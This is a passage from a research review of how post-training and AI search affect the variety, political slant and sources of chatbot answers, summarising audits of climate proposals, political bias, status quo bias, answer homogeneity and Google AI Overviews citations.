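| Landlord reform | −3.1 | 22 times lower | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 27 times lower | 0.4% |

Variety, measured by embedding distance, fell by only about a sixth, while some topics became dominant and others almost vanished. Embedding distance can therefore fall modestly even when what readers learn about changes a lot.

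These results also complicate Peter and colleagues' explanation of the climate findings as a bias towards technical fixes and away from social and economic change. Universal basic income would be a major economic reform, yet it was among the proposals that gained most. Both sets of results fit better with a simpler account, in which post-trained models settle on the proposals that people most often associate with a problem. Nobody has tested this account directly. That would require measuring how often each proposal appears in ordinary writing on the subject.

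### When an omission is justified

Counting topics does not show which ones an answer should include. A one-sentence reply to a question about the best climate solution has to leave out nearly all of the 48 topics, and naming renewable energy is not a mistake. The base models' answers are not a standard to aim for either. One answer from the OLMo 3 base model stated that fixing the economic system would solve the climate problem and dismissed every other proposal as a short-term political measure.

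Leaving out a claim is justified when the evidence settles the question. Readers are better off, for example, when a model stops repeating the false claim that the planet is not warming. *EcoEval*, a set of tests for how models handle climate change, reflects this distinction between settled and unsettled questions. It scores whether a model gives correct information and corrects misconceptions separately from whether it is balanced about policy.

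Policy questions are usually only partly factual. Researchers can estimate what a nuclear power station costs and how much carbon it saves, but those estimates don't settle how a country should weigh the cost against the risk of an accident, or who should pay. Nuclear power produces little carbon, so it is relevant to a question about the climate crisis. If a model never mentions it, the omission in effect makes that judgement for the reader. Peter and colleagues make a similar case for social change. They cite the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, as evidence that social changes often cut emissions faster and more cheaply than technology alone. If so, that is a reason for models to mention them, though it doesn't show how often they should.

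Leaving out a serious option is much harder to defend when someone asks for the main options than when they ask for a one-sentence answer about the best one. None of the 64 requests asked for the main options, so the study shows what the models put first but is weaker evidence about what they would leave out of a fuller answer.

### Political stances

Most research on slant has measured stances. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*) and Durmus and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to survey answers with how people had answered. Durmus and colleagues used questions from surveys around the world. According to Peter and colleagues, this line of work shows that models mostly reflect the views of a small, privileged group, and that post-training strengthens the effect.

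Many later studies gave models political questionnaires and found that they leaned left. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that the format may produce much of this lean. A questionnaire forces the model to agree or disagree with a statement, but a chatbot answering an ordinary question can say that there are arguments on both sides. Tam had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences, many on political subjects. The base model took partisan positions, though not always the same party's. It called Medicare for All (a proposal for public health insurance in the United States) a disaster and access to abortion a right. The post-trained model described the insurance proposal neutrally and listed arguments about abortion.

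By this account, post-training reduced the variety of the answers but gave each reader more than one side. Tam's other measurements are consistent with this. She found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democratic members, and scored each prompt along it. The scores ranged over 1.75 points in the base model and 0.40 in the post-trained one. But she derived this direction from the post-trained model, so the base model's scores may not correspond to party, and the texts are better evidence. A neutrally worded list can also still favour one side, for example by giving three strong arguments for it and three weak ones for the other.

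Forced choices do not account for every finding of slant. Röttger and colleagues' *IssueBench* (2026) uses realistic requests for writing help instead of questionnaires. According to Peter and colleagues, it still found consistent bias on political issues, which was similar across models from different developers.

Answers that a model gives as a centrist may also score away from the centre on a political questionnaire. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) scored models on the Political Compass, a test that places people on a left-right scale and an authoritarian-libertarian one. The models' answers to the individual statements put them on the libertarian left. When told to answer as centrists, the models gave answers that closely matched the ones they gave without that instruction. Someone who suspects a slant and asks for a centrist answer may therefore get nearly the same answer.

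The user's politics can change the result too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave ten models short biographies of the user. Liberal and conservative biographies moved answers towards opposite sides of an issue. In the open models, stated political preferences accounted for 12 to 37 per cent of the variation in answers after allowing for other factors, and no other personal detail accounted for more than 2 per cent. Tests of the default answer are therefore a poor guide to the answers a user will get when the model has been given their politics. The size of the effect in free text is less certain for closed models, because the three models used to classify their answers agreed only 40 to 58 per cent of the time.

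Developers also test their own products. OpenAI published *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, which *Poli-Bias* (2026) cites in its study of bias about international conflicts. A developer can test the system as users receive it, but the developer also chooses the issues and decides what counts as even-handed, so its results need checking against tests that others designed. A test that only checks whether a model treats two named sides equally will miss any position that the model leaves out of both answers.

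### Advice

Slant may matter most when people ask what to do. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) asked six models, three open and three closed, 220 contested questions, ranging from whether governments should cancel student debt to which of two designs a software team should use. The researchers first made each model choose between two answers to establish its position. They then asked it to argue for each side and, separately, to advise a user facing the decision.

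All six models argued well for either side, with almost no trace of their own position. When they gave advice, however, all six shifted towards the position they had chosen earlier, though the size of the shift varied greatly. A test of whether a model can argue both sides would have missed this shift. On public policy, one model might go along with the user's inclination, another might press its own view and another might decline to take a side.

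### Favouring what already exists

In October 2026 several outlets reported that chatbots favour the status quo. They were covering *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (Wynes, Shah and Milardović, *Environmental Research Communications*). The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) summarises the findings, and ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the study's design.

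The main experiment used 24 policy dilemmas. In one, a political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1 per cent. In the matching version, the pause is already policy, and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The researchers varied the size of the loss from 1 to 100 per cent and collected 28,800 answers from six chatbots. On average, the chatbots supported a plan 70 per cent of the time when it already existed and 34 per cent of the time when it was new.

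*How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course. Like the figure of almost 50 for renewable energy, this is a ratio of odds reported as a ratio of probabilities. The models were about twice as likely to support existing plans. The two percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5, so the published 7.5 probably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same dilemma.

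A chatbot that resists change can favour either political side, depending on the current policy. In the wind turbine example, it protects emissions savings when the pause is new and gives some of them up when the pause is already in place.

A tendency to answer "no" could produce the same pattern in that example, since "no" rejects both the new pause and the repeal of the old one. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes this tendency in a study of moral dilemmas, where models leaned towards "no" even when rewording the question made "yes" the equivalent answer. People showed no such pattern. The models were also more likely than people to endorse doing nothing.

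Outside the policy dilemmas, the evidence of a bias towards the status quo is mixed. The chatbots suggested electric cars less often than people already buy them in almost every place the researchers tested, including Norway, where most new cars are electric. They were also more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but that may be good advice for a person who already has a charger at home. Their suggestions for recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. Wynes notes that favouring established practice may be desirable in other areas, such as medicine.

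The finding has precedents. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) asked models to divide a transport budget and found that they favoured whichever split the question presented as the current one, though GPT-4o did so less. UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* describes a study in which four chatbots promoted cautious, incremental answers to nine environmental problems. None of these studies compares models before and after preference training, so the lean could have another cause. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) raises the concern that models reproduce established ideas and under-represent proposals for deeper change because they learn mainly from historical text. Preference training could have a similar effect if raters penalise risky advice. Giving these dilemmas to base models and their post-trained versions would help separate the two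 explanations.

### When a model cannot give the other side

A slanted default does less harm if users can get another view by asking for it. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of six cultural-value dimensions and measured how this affected both the default slant and users' ability to get another view. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning, averaged over both directions of training. The last column gives the results after they then trained the model only to identify which answer matched which value.

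| | Before | After one-sided training | After training on identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to answer for each side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identifies the answer that matches each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The extra training restored steerability and left the default mostly in place. This suggests the model failed to follow instructions largely because it could no longer identify the other side's answer. However, the prompts for the two tasks were very similar, so some of the recovery may come from training on the format.

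Multiple-choice tests also exaggerate the loss. Dierking and colleagues had the models answer in their own words, and another model rated how far each answer supported the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When they asked for the side that training had opposed, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the answers still supported the requested side on average.

The strength of the KL penalty (β) made a large difference with DPO. After training at β = 2, GPT-4.1 mini followed instructions for both sides on over 80 per cent of questions. At β = 0.05, which is within the range developers commonly use, it did so on fewer than 25 per cent.

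Disagreement among raters did little to protect the minority's view. For the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues made simulated raters favour the minority's side on a random quarter of the training questions. The reward model learned the majority's general preference and applied it to nearly all questions, including many where the raters had favoured the minority's side. With the weakest KL penalty, the trained model chose the majority's side 93 per cent of the time, about the same as when the raters were unanimous. When the split was 55 to 45, it chose the majority's side 70 per cent of the time. The minority lost ground here because the reward model generalised across questions. This effect adds to the sharpening that the RLHF formula predicts for each question on its own.

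These experiments isolate a cause, but Dierking and colleagues say the experiments do not describe deployed models. Each model was trained on only 219 to 254 questions about a single value, repeated over three passes, whereas developers train on a far broader mix.

In a second experiment, Dierking and colleagues found smaller effects using 719 real survey questions about politics, on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagreed. Before further training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82 per cent of the test questions. Training it towards either group raised the share of answers that matched that group to 93 per cent on average and reduced steerability from 46 to 31 per cent. Yet the model became better at identifying each group's answer, improving from 13 to 33 per cent. Failure to recognise the other side's answers therefore cannot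 explain the fall in steerability here, so the explanation that fits the cultural-value questions may not hold for politics.

Deployed models have kept much of this ability, since all six in *Advising or Convincing?* could argue for either side. They are worse at reproducing differences between groups of people. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that models overestimated concern about the climate in groups with little of it and underestimated it in concerned groups. They also applied the same differences between men and women to every ethnic group, which was roughly right for White and Hispanic Americans but wrong for Black Americans. In 2024, at least seven US federal agencies were using AI tools to analyse public comments on environmental rules. If those tools make the same errors, officials could underestimate how much the public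 disagrees.

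## Chatbot answers compared with one another and with web search

Several audits compare finished chatbots with the practical alternatives, web search and other chatbots. Chatbots' pooled answers contain fewer distinct claims than web search results do, although recent models have come closer. Different chatbots also give similar answers to open-ended requests, but how similar they are, and whether the similarity is growing, depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

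### Counting claims

The largest audit of chatbots' claims is by Wright and colleagues, who first posted it in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. They tested 27 finished models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI GPT families on 155 topics. The newest model was GPT-5, released in August 2025. Thirty of the topics were general, such as nuclear weapons and universal basic income. The other 125, such as the Falklands War and K-pop, each related to one of 12 countries.

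Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about every topic, once from memory and once with search results. This produced 1.7 million answers containing 70 million claims. The table compares the answers' average Hill-Shannon diversity (the effective number of claims) with that of up to 40 Google results per topic. The first two rows are statistical estimates.

| | Effective number of claims per topic |
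|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, with search results | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Web search | 3,110 |

Search was 18.7 per cent more diverse than GPT-5, which means that GPT-5 was 15.7 per cent less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison but keeps the first figure, reporting that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than Google. The gap was much wider for most models, and the average model working from memory had less than a third of the diversity of search.

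The true gap is probably larger. Many claims appeared only once in the web pages, which indicates that this sample covered a much smaller share of the available claims than the samples of each model's answers did. Wright and colleagues trimmed the models' samples to equal coverage but could not raise the coverage of search, so they treat 18.7 per cent as a minimum. However, errors in grouping could overstate the diversity of search if the software is more likely to miss a match between claims from different writers than between claims from one model.

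At most model sizes, diversity rose over successive releases in every family except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains in a single generation, and GPT-5 was more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o. Some of the increase could come from longer, more detailed answers. The measure pools claims across answers, so a model that gives everyone the same long answer scores higher than one that gives everyone the same short answer.

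### Size, retrieval and country

Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, the effective number of claims per topic was 219 higher for models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 186 lower for those with 27 billion or more. Peter and colleagues also found that large post-trained models gave more uniform answers than small ones in their study of climate solutions. The newer commercial models they tested gave somewhat more varied answers than the large post-trained models, but no more varied than the small ones.

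Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same material on a topic, but they did not test this. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, since the measure counts invented claims like any others. Size does not fully determine the score either, as GPT-5 scored higher than all the small models, although OpenAI does not disclose its size.

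Giving models search results made their answers about 70 per cent more diverse on average. General topics and those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than topics from the other countries. The researchers ran their searches from the US, which may have left out material about some places. Retrieval helped most where the search results were most varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics, so answers based on search results reflect much of the breadth or narrowness of those results. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if models come to write most of the pages that search engines return.

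To see whose account of a country the models gave, they also matched the claims that models made from memory about eight countries to the English and local-language Wikipedia articles on the same topics. In five countries, the models reproduced a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local ones. No country showed a significant difference in the other direction. Every request was in English, so people who ask in the local language might get a different account. Article length could also explain part of the difference, because a longer English article contains more claims for a model to match.

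### What the gap means for one reader

The audit compares 200 answers with up to 40 web pages, but a person is more likely to read one answer or open a few links. The researchers capped each answer at about 2,100 tokens, the median length of the web pages. A full-length answer is therefore about as long as a typical page, but the audit does not show which of the two contains more claims or viewpoints.

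The results are more relevant to what a large group of people learns collectively. Even then, the figure for search describes what people could find, and what they read depends on which links they open. If a thousand people search for the Falklands War and nearly all of them open only the first result, together they read little more than one page, however varied the other 39 results are. They might have come across more claims in total if each had asked a chatbot in their own words. Dustin Wright, the study's first author, told the University of Copenhagen that people are largely exposed to the same information again and again. That is an inference from what the models wrote, because the study did not observe any readers.

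The gap also cannot be attributed to preference training, because all 27 models had already been post-trained and there is no base model to show how diverse their answers were before. Some of the gap may come from pretraining, and some from the difference between one model and dozens of separate writers. To estimate how much post-training contributes, researchers would have to give the base models the same requests and count their claims in the same way.

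### Asking again or asking another chatbot

Someone who wants a different answer can repeat the question or try another chatbot. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tested how much variety this offers. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington, *Allen School researchers earn NeurIPS Best Paper Award for Artificial Hivemind effect*, 2026). The figures here come from the version revised in October 2026.

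The researchers picked out 26,070 requests with many possible good answers from real conversations in WildChat. Of these, 58 per cent asked for creative content, 15 per cent for brainstorming and 24 per cent for an explanation of a concept, with some requests in more than one category. They then chose 100 requests and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The main results cover 25 of these models.

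The similarity scores come from comparing embeddings, and the highest possible score is 1. In 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

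In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, found the 50 that were most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would have come from a single model.

For comparison, randomly paired answers, which mostly respond to different requests, had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But as Schaeffer and colleagues point out in their critique, any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher because they share a subject. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The original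 study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were more alike than a shared subject would explain, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline.

The count of eight models is also ambiguous. If the models were impossible to tell apart, the 50 most similar answers would be like a random draw from the pool. Such a draw would miss any given model about 13 per cent of the time, so about 22 of the 25 models would appear. The observed count of eight is closer to one than to 22.

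A test that did not use embeddings provides better evidence of repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a metaphor about time, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, compared with 90.2 per cent of the original models' answers. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has a matching set of human answers to show whether people would give the same answer as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

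The effect of similar answers also depends on the request. If thousands of people get the same motto, mottos become less varied, but nobody is misinformed. When people ask what inflation is, models that answer correctly will tend to give similar answers. Similarity matters most for people's knowledge when they ask about disputed subjects, and the overall figures do not separate these requests from the rest.

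*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, using 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. One measure matches two answers sentence by sentence instead of comparing each answer as a whole. On its scale, where 0 means identical content, the average distance was 0.263 between two answers from the same model and 0.321 between answers from different models. Asking a different chatbot therefore gave only about a fifth more variety in content than asking the same one again. The models differed far more in their choice of words and in how they opened and closed an answer. Readers may overestimate how much new content a second chatbot provides because its answer looks and sounds different.

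### Are answers becoming more alike?

Wright and colleagues found that most families of models had become more diverse over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*. They tested 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a shoe, and answered the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The researchers compared the answers of models that different developers released at around the same time.

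On the Alternate Uses Task, the average embedding distance between models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest, but on the open-ended requests it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. When the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times using different models to represent each developer, the distance fell every time.

Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, but their data do not show this. Each model answered each request only once, so the study measures only how similar different models' answers are. Each model could have become more inventive even as their answers grew more alike. The researchers also compared whole lists of uses without controlling for length. If newer models write longer lists, those lists may overlap more simply because they include more of the obvious uses.

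The two trends can both be real because one concerns variety within each chatbot's answers and the other concerns variety between chatbots. Suppose that in 2023 two chatbots each gave three facts about K-pop, with none in common, and that in 2026 both give the same ten. Each chatbot now gives more facts, so someone who uses either one learns more than before. But their answers are now identical, so consulting the second chatbot no longer adds anything.

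The results also depend on the measure. When Wright and colleagues reran their analysis on the same answers using embedding similarity instead of claims, most of the upward trend disappeared, with GPT-5 among the few exceptions. The effects of model size and retrieval also disappeared. They used the same embedding model as Patel and colleagues. Embeddings are poor at detecting disagreement. For example, a sentence that calls the mathematician Claude Shannon the father of information theory and a sentence that denies it have a similarity of 0.94.

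Qiu and colleagues found both trends in a single set of answers from five families of open models, with one release from each family in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0 per cent as their answers became closer in overall subject matter, in line with the results on creative tasks. But the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6 per cent as the specific content of the answers moved further apart.

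People rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, to test which measure is closer to what readers notice. The sentence-by-sentence measure correlated with these ratings at 0.61, compared with 0.42 for whole-answer embeddings. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to doubt that a fall in embedding distance alone means that chatbots are converging on the same content.

Qiu and colleagues' results are less encouraging about repetition within a model. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures, and on 17 of those 22 the answers became more alike. This is harder to reconcile with the rising diversity of claims. One difference is that Qiu and colleagues repeated each request word for word, while Wright and colleagues used 200 different wordings. A newer model that follows instructions more closely could give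 nearly the same answer to the same request, but quite different answers when asked for a lecture and for a blog post. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, people would learn more by rewording a question than by repeating it.

| | Wright and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 wordings for each topic | Creative and open-ended tasks | Open-ended tasks, repeated word for word |
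| Comparison | Claims within one model's pooled answers | One answer each from different developers' models | Answers within and between models |
| Newest models | August 2025 | July 2026 | 2026 |
| Trend | More varied in most families | More alike | More repetition within models, mixed results between them |

None of these audits includes a model released after July 2026. The 15 newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 on metaphors, close to the level in the original study. For claims about the world, the measurements stop at GPT-5, so they can't show whether diversity has kept rising.

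### Possible causes of similarity between models

Developers train on much of the same web text, so their models may learn the same associations before post-training begins. They also train on other models' answers, as the Olmo 3 developers did, and web text contains a growing amount of chatbot output. Similar preference data could also push different models towards the same answers, as the formula for the RLHF optimum predicts. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data, synthetic data and alignment as possible explanations, but do not test them. Commercial developers keep most details of their training secret, so outsiders cannot easily separate the causes.

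The most direct evidence on preference training comes from Qiu and colleagues, who compared two open model lines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages of training. The average embedding distance between the two lines' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning. It fell by about a third, to 0.172, after DPO, and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The answers also became more alike in wording and sentence-level content. But both lines come from the Allen Institute for AI, and any overlap in their preference data could explain part of the convergence, so lines with preference data from separate sources might converge less.

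Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the pull towards certain answers begins in pretraining and that later stages only reveal or strengthen it. They tested the same two model lines on the *Artificial Hivemind* requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests, and the later stages raised it only modestly. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Schaeffer and colleagues used the same embedding model and found a similarity of about 0.7 between answers that expressed different ideas.

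Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about a thousand examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. None of the examples covered the five topics they later tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics, so these preferences must have come from pretraining. When the researchers added one example that used the favoured comparison, its share rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers, depending on the topic. Adding one example that compared the topic to food, such as time to a sandwich, had no effect.

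The paper concludes that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. One of its results contradicts this, because the model learned to compare time to food when the same example appeared five to seven times. Commercial fine-tuning sets contain far more examples, with many more opportunities for repetition.

Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models, using a prompt that began with a cheerful offer of help. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Base models from different developers can therefore share favourite metaphors before any post-training. However, the prompt resembled the start of a chatbot's reply. If the pretraining data included text from earlier chatbots, the models may have been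 copying habits that those chatbots acquired in their own preference training. The researchers did not analyse the pretraining data, so they could not rule this out.

A controlled experiment with two parts could separate these causes, but none of these studies ran either part. In the first, researchers would train several base models on separate collections of text, give them all the same preference training, and measure whether their answers moved closer together. In the second, they would train copies of one base model on preference data from unrelated groups of raters and measure how far the copies' answers moved apart.

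## The sources that AI search selects

When a chatbot searches the web before answering, its answer depends on both the pages the search returns and the model's training. Most audits from 2025 and 2026 find that AI search uses many sources that don't appear on the first page of ordinary search results, and that its sources are somewhat less popular. But its answers cover no more subtopics than ordinary results do, and readers rarely open the cited pages.

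Much of the evidence concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many ordinary search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month.

### From a question to a cited answer

When someone asks an AI search product whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre, the system first decides whether to search at all. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five AI search systems in September 2025. A version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search usually cited no pages, while Google's AI Overviews typically cited nine. Google also decides which searches get an AI Overview, and its policy can change sharply. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same queries in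 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1 to 66 per cent.

If the system does search, the model may first rewrite the question as one or more queries. The queries "congestion charge benefits" and "arguments against congestion charges" would return different pages. The search engine then retrieves and ranks pages, and the system selects passages from them. The model writes an answer from these passages and attaches citations. Some systems search and read several times before they answer.

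Preference training can affect how the language model words its search queries, which passages it uses, how it combines them, and how many sources it cites. The model may also discard pages that the search engine ranked highly. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that models that reason before answering filtered out irrelevant sources and cited fewer pages than similar models without reasoning.

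The search engine does most of the page ranking. In AI Overviews, a custom Gemini model works alongside Google's ranking system and its database of facts, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Companies publish little about how these parts interact, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a source is missing because the search engine ranked it low or because the model did not use it.

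Publishers can also keep their pages out of AI answers. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, although the other two systems each used them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, a crawler setting. Blocking it stops Google from using a site's pages to train future Gemini models or to support Gemini's answers. Someone who saw only Gemini's citations might have mistaken these gaps for bias in the model.

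AI Overviews also used blocked sites less than ordinary search did, even after the researchers allowed for the sites' popularity and subject. Google says the setting does not affect AI Overviews, so the reason is unclear.

### Sources beyond the first page

AI Overviews cite about as many pages as an ordinary search shows, but mostly different ones. In Kirsten and colleagues' tests, 53 per cent of the sites AI Overviews drew on did not appear in the top ten ordinary results, and 27 per cent did not appear in the top 100. Grossman and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of links two systems shared by the number of distinct links across both. The average for AI Overviews and ordinary search was 0.18, which means they shared roughly three links out of about nine each.

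Some of this difference is chance, since two AI Overviews for the same query also differ, with an average score of 0.66. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, ordinary Google results overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with the sources in AI Overviews (0.23). The Bing comparison covers only 100 queries, but it suggests that switching from ordinary Google to AI Overviews changes a person's sources less than switching to Bing does.

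Most of the audits also find that AI Overviews rely less on the biggest sites.

| | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Sites among the 1,000 most popular (Kirsten and colleagues) | 34% | 38% |
| Links to the 1,000 most popular sites (Grossman and colleagues) | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| Top link goes to one of the 1,000 most popular sites (Grossman and colleagues) | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Links to the 100 sites that appear most often (Xu and colleagues) | 57.1% | 72.3% |

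The difference is small across all links and larger for the top link. Besides small sites, AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often, and cited government and educational sites less often.

The last row comes from 55,393 trending queries that Xu and colleagues ran between 13 March and 21 April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview. They counted every link on the first page of results, about 32 per query. Half of these links led to social media, video sites and similar platforms, compared with 14 per cent of AI Overview citations. Much of the concentration in ordinary results therefore comes from sites such as YouTube and Facebook. Ordinary results also linked to about twice as many different sites in total as AI Overviews did, because they had four times as many links.

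Aral and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about popular sites. In 2.8 million search results collected across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, AI search linked more often to the 1,000 most popular sites and less often to obscure ones. The text of AI answers also varied less than the text of ordinary results, even after the researchers rewrote a sample of both in the same style. They used different queries, a different ranking of site popularity and many more countries, and any of these could explain the disagreement about sites. Scoring the results from one set of queries with both rankings would show whether the choice of ranking matters.

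### Concentration on a few news outlets

How heavily AI search concentrates its news citations on a few outlets varies greatly between companies. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations by 12 models from March to May 2025, about 9 per cent of which went to news outlets. OpenAI's models gave 67.3 per cent of their news citations to the 20 outlets they cited most, compared with 31.9 per cent for Google's models and 28.5 per cent for Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8 per cent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2 per cent.

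OpenAI had licensing agreements with several of the outlets that its models cited most, including the Associated Press, the Financial Times and Time. Yang did not test whether these deals increased citations. The business-school researchers Agarwal and Sen point out on the website ProMarket that large publishers have more power than small ones to negotiate such deals, so licensing could concentrate visibility as well as money.

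Sources are even more concentrated on Baidu, China's largest search engine, across all kinds of site. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the sites that appeared in Baidu's and Google's AI answers to Chinese queries. On a scale where 0 means every site appears equally often and values near 1 mean a few sites dominate, Baidu scored 0.895 and Google 0.500. Baidu's most frequent site accounted for 27.1 per cent of appearances, and Google's for 6.6 per cent. The audit also found that similarity between answers is a poor guide to which sources they display.

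### Reliability and political leaning

AI search can use better or worse sources than ordinary search, depending partly on which ordinary results it is compared with. Xu and colleagues scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1 by combining existing ratings of news sites. AI Overview sources averaged 0.73, and all first-page links averaged 0.61. But when they compared results for the same query, the top ordinary result averaged 0.78 and the AI Overview's sources 0.74. Someone who opens only the first ordinary result therefore gets a slightly more credible source, on average, than those the AI Overview uses. AI Overviews score higher than the first page as a whole mainly because they leave out the less credible links further down.

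Other audits are less favourable to AI search. Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones in AI search. For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4 per cent of the rated sources in AI Overviews were of questionable credibility, compared with 10.6 per cent for ordinary search and 15.0 per cent for Gemini. Only about half of the sources were rated, so the small difference between AI Overviews and ordinary search is weak evidence that AI Overviews use less credible sources.

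An AI answer can cite good sources and still make claims that those sources don't support. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. They found no support for 11 per cent of the claims, mostly because no cited page mentioned them. The true share may be lower, because the researchers did not read cited social media posts, and because some pages, such as weather forecasts, had changed since the answer appeared. If the social media posts supported all the doubtful claims in the answers that cited them, the share would fall to about 5 per cent.

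Yang describes a "pronounced liberal bias" in news citations. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3 and 1.2 per cent of citations, depending on the company. But most citations, including 85 per cent of OpenAI's, went to outlets that Yang classed as centrist. The classification is based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter, so it measures the politics of the outlet's audience more directly than the content of its articles.

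Yang also did not compare AI search with ordinary search, and earlier audits found that ordinary Google results favoured left-leaning outlets too. Aral and colleagues compared the two and found that AI search cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. AI search could rarely cite right-leaning outlets and still lean less to the left than ordinary search, so both findings can be true.

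### What the answers cover

Searching more pages does not necessarily help an AI system cover more concepts in its answer. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main concepts in the results for each query, then measured the share that each system covered. The AI systems averaged between 71 and 78 per cent, and the titles and snippets of ordinary results covered 78 per cent. The first five ordinary results usually reached high coverage, so the extra pages behind an AI Overview added little.

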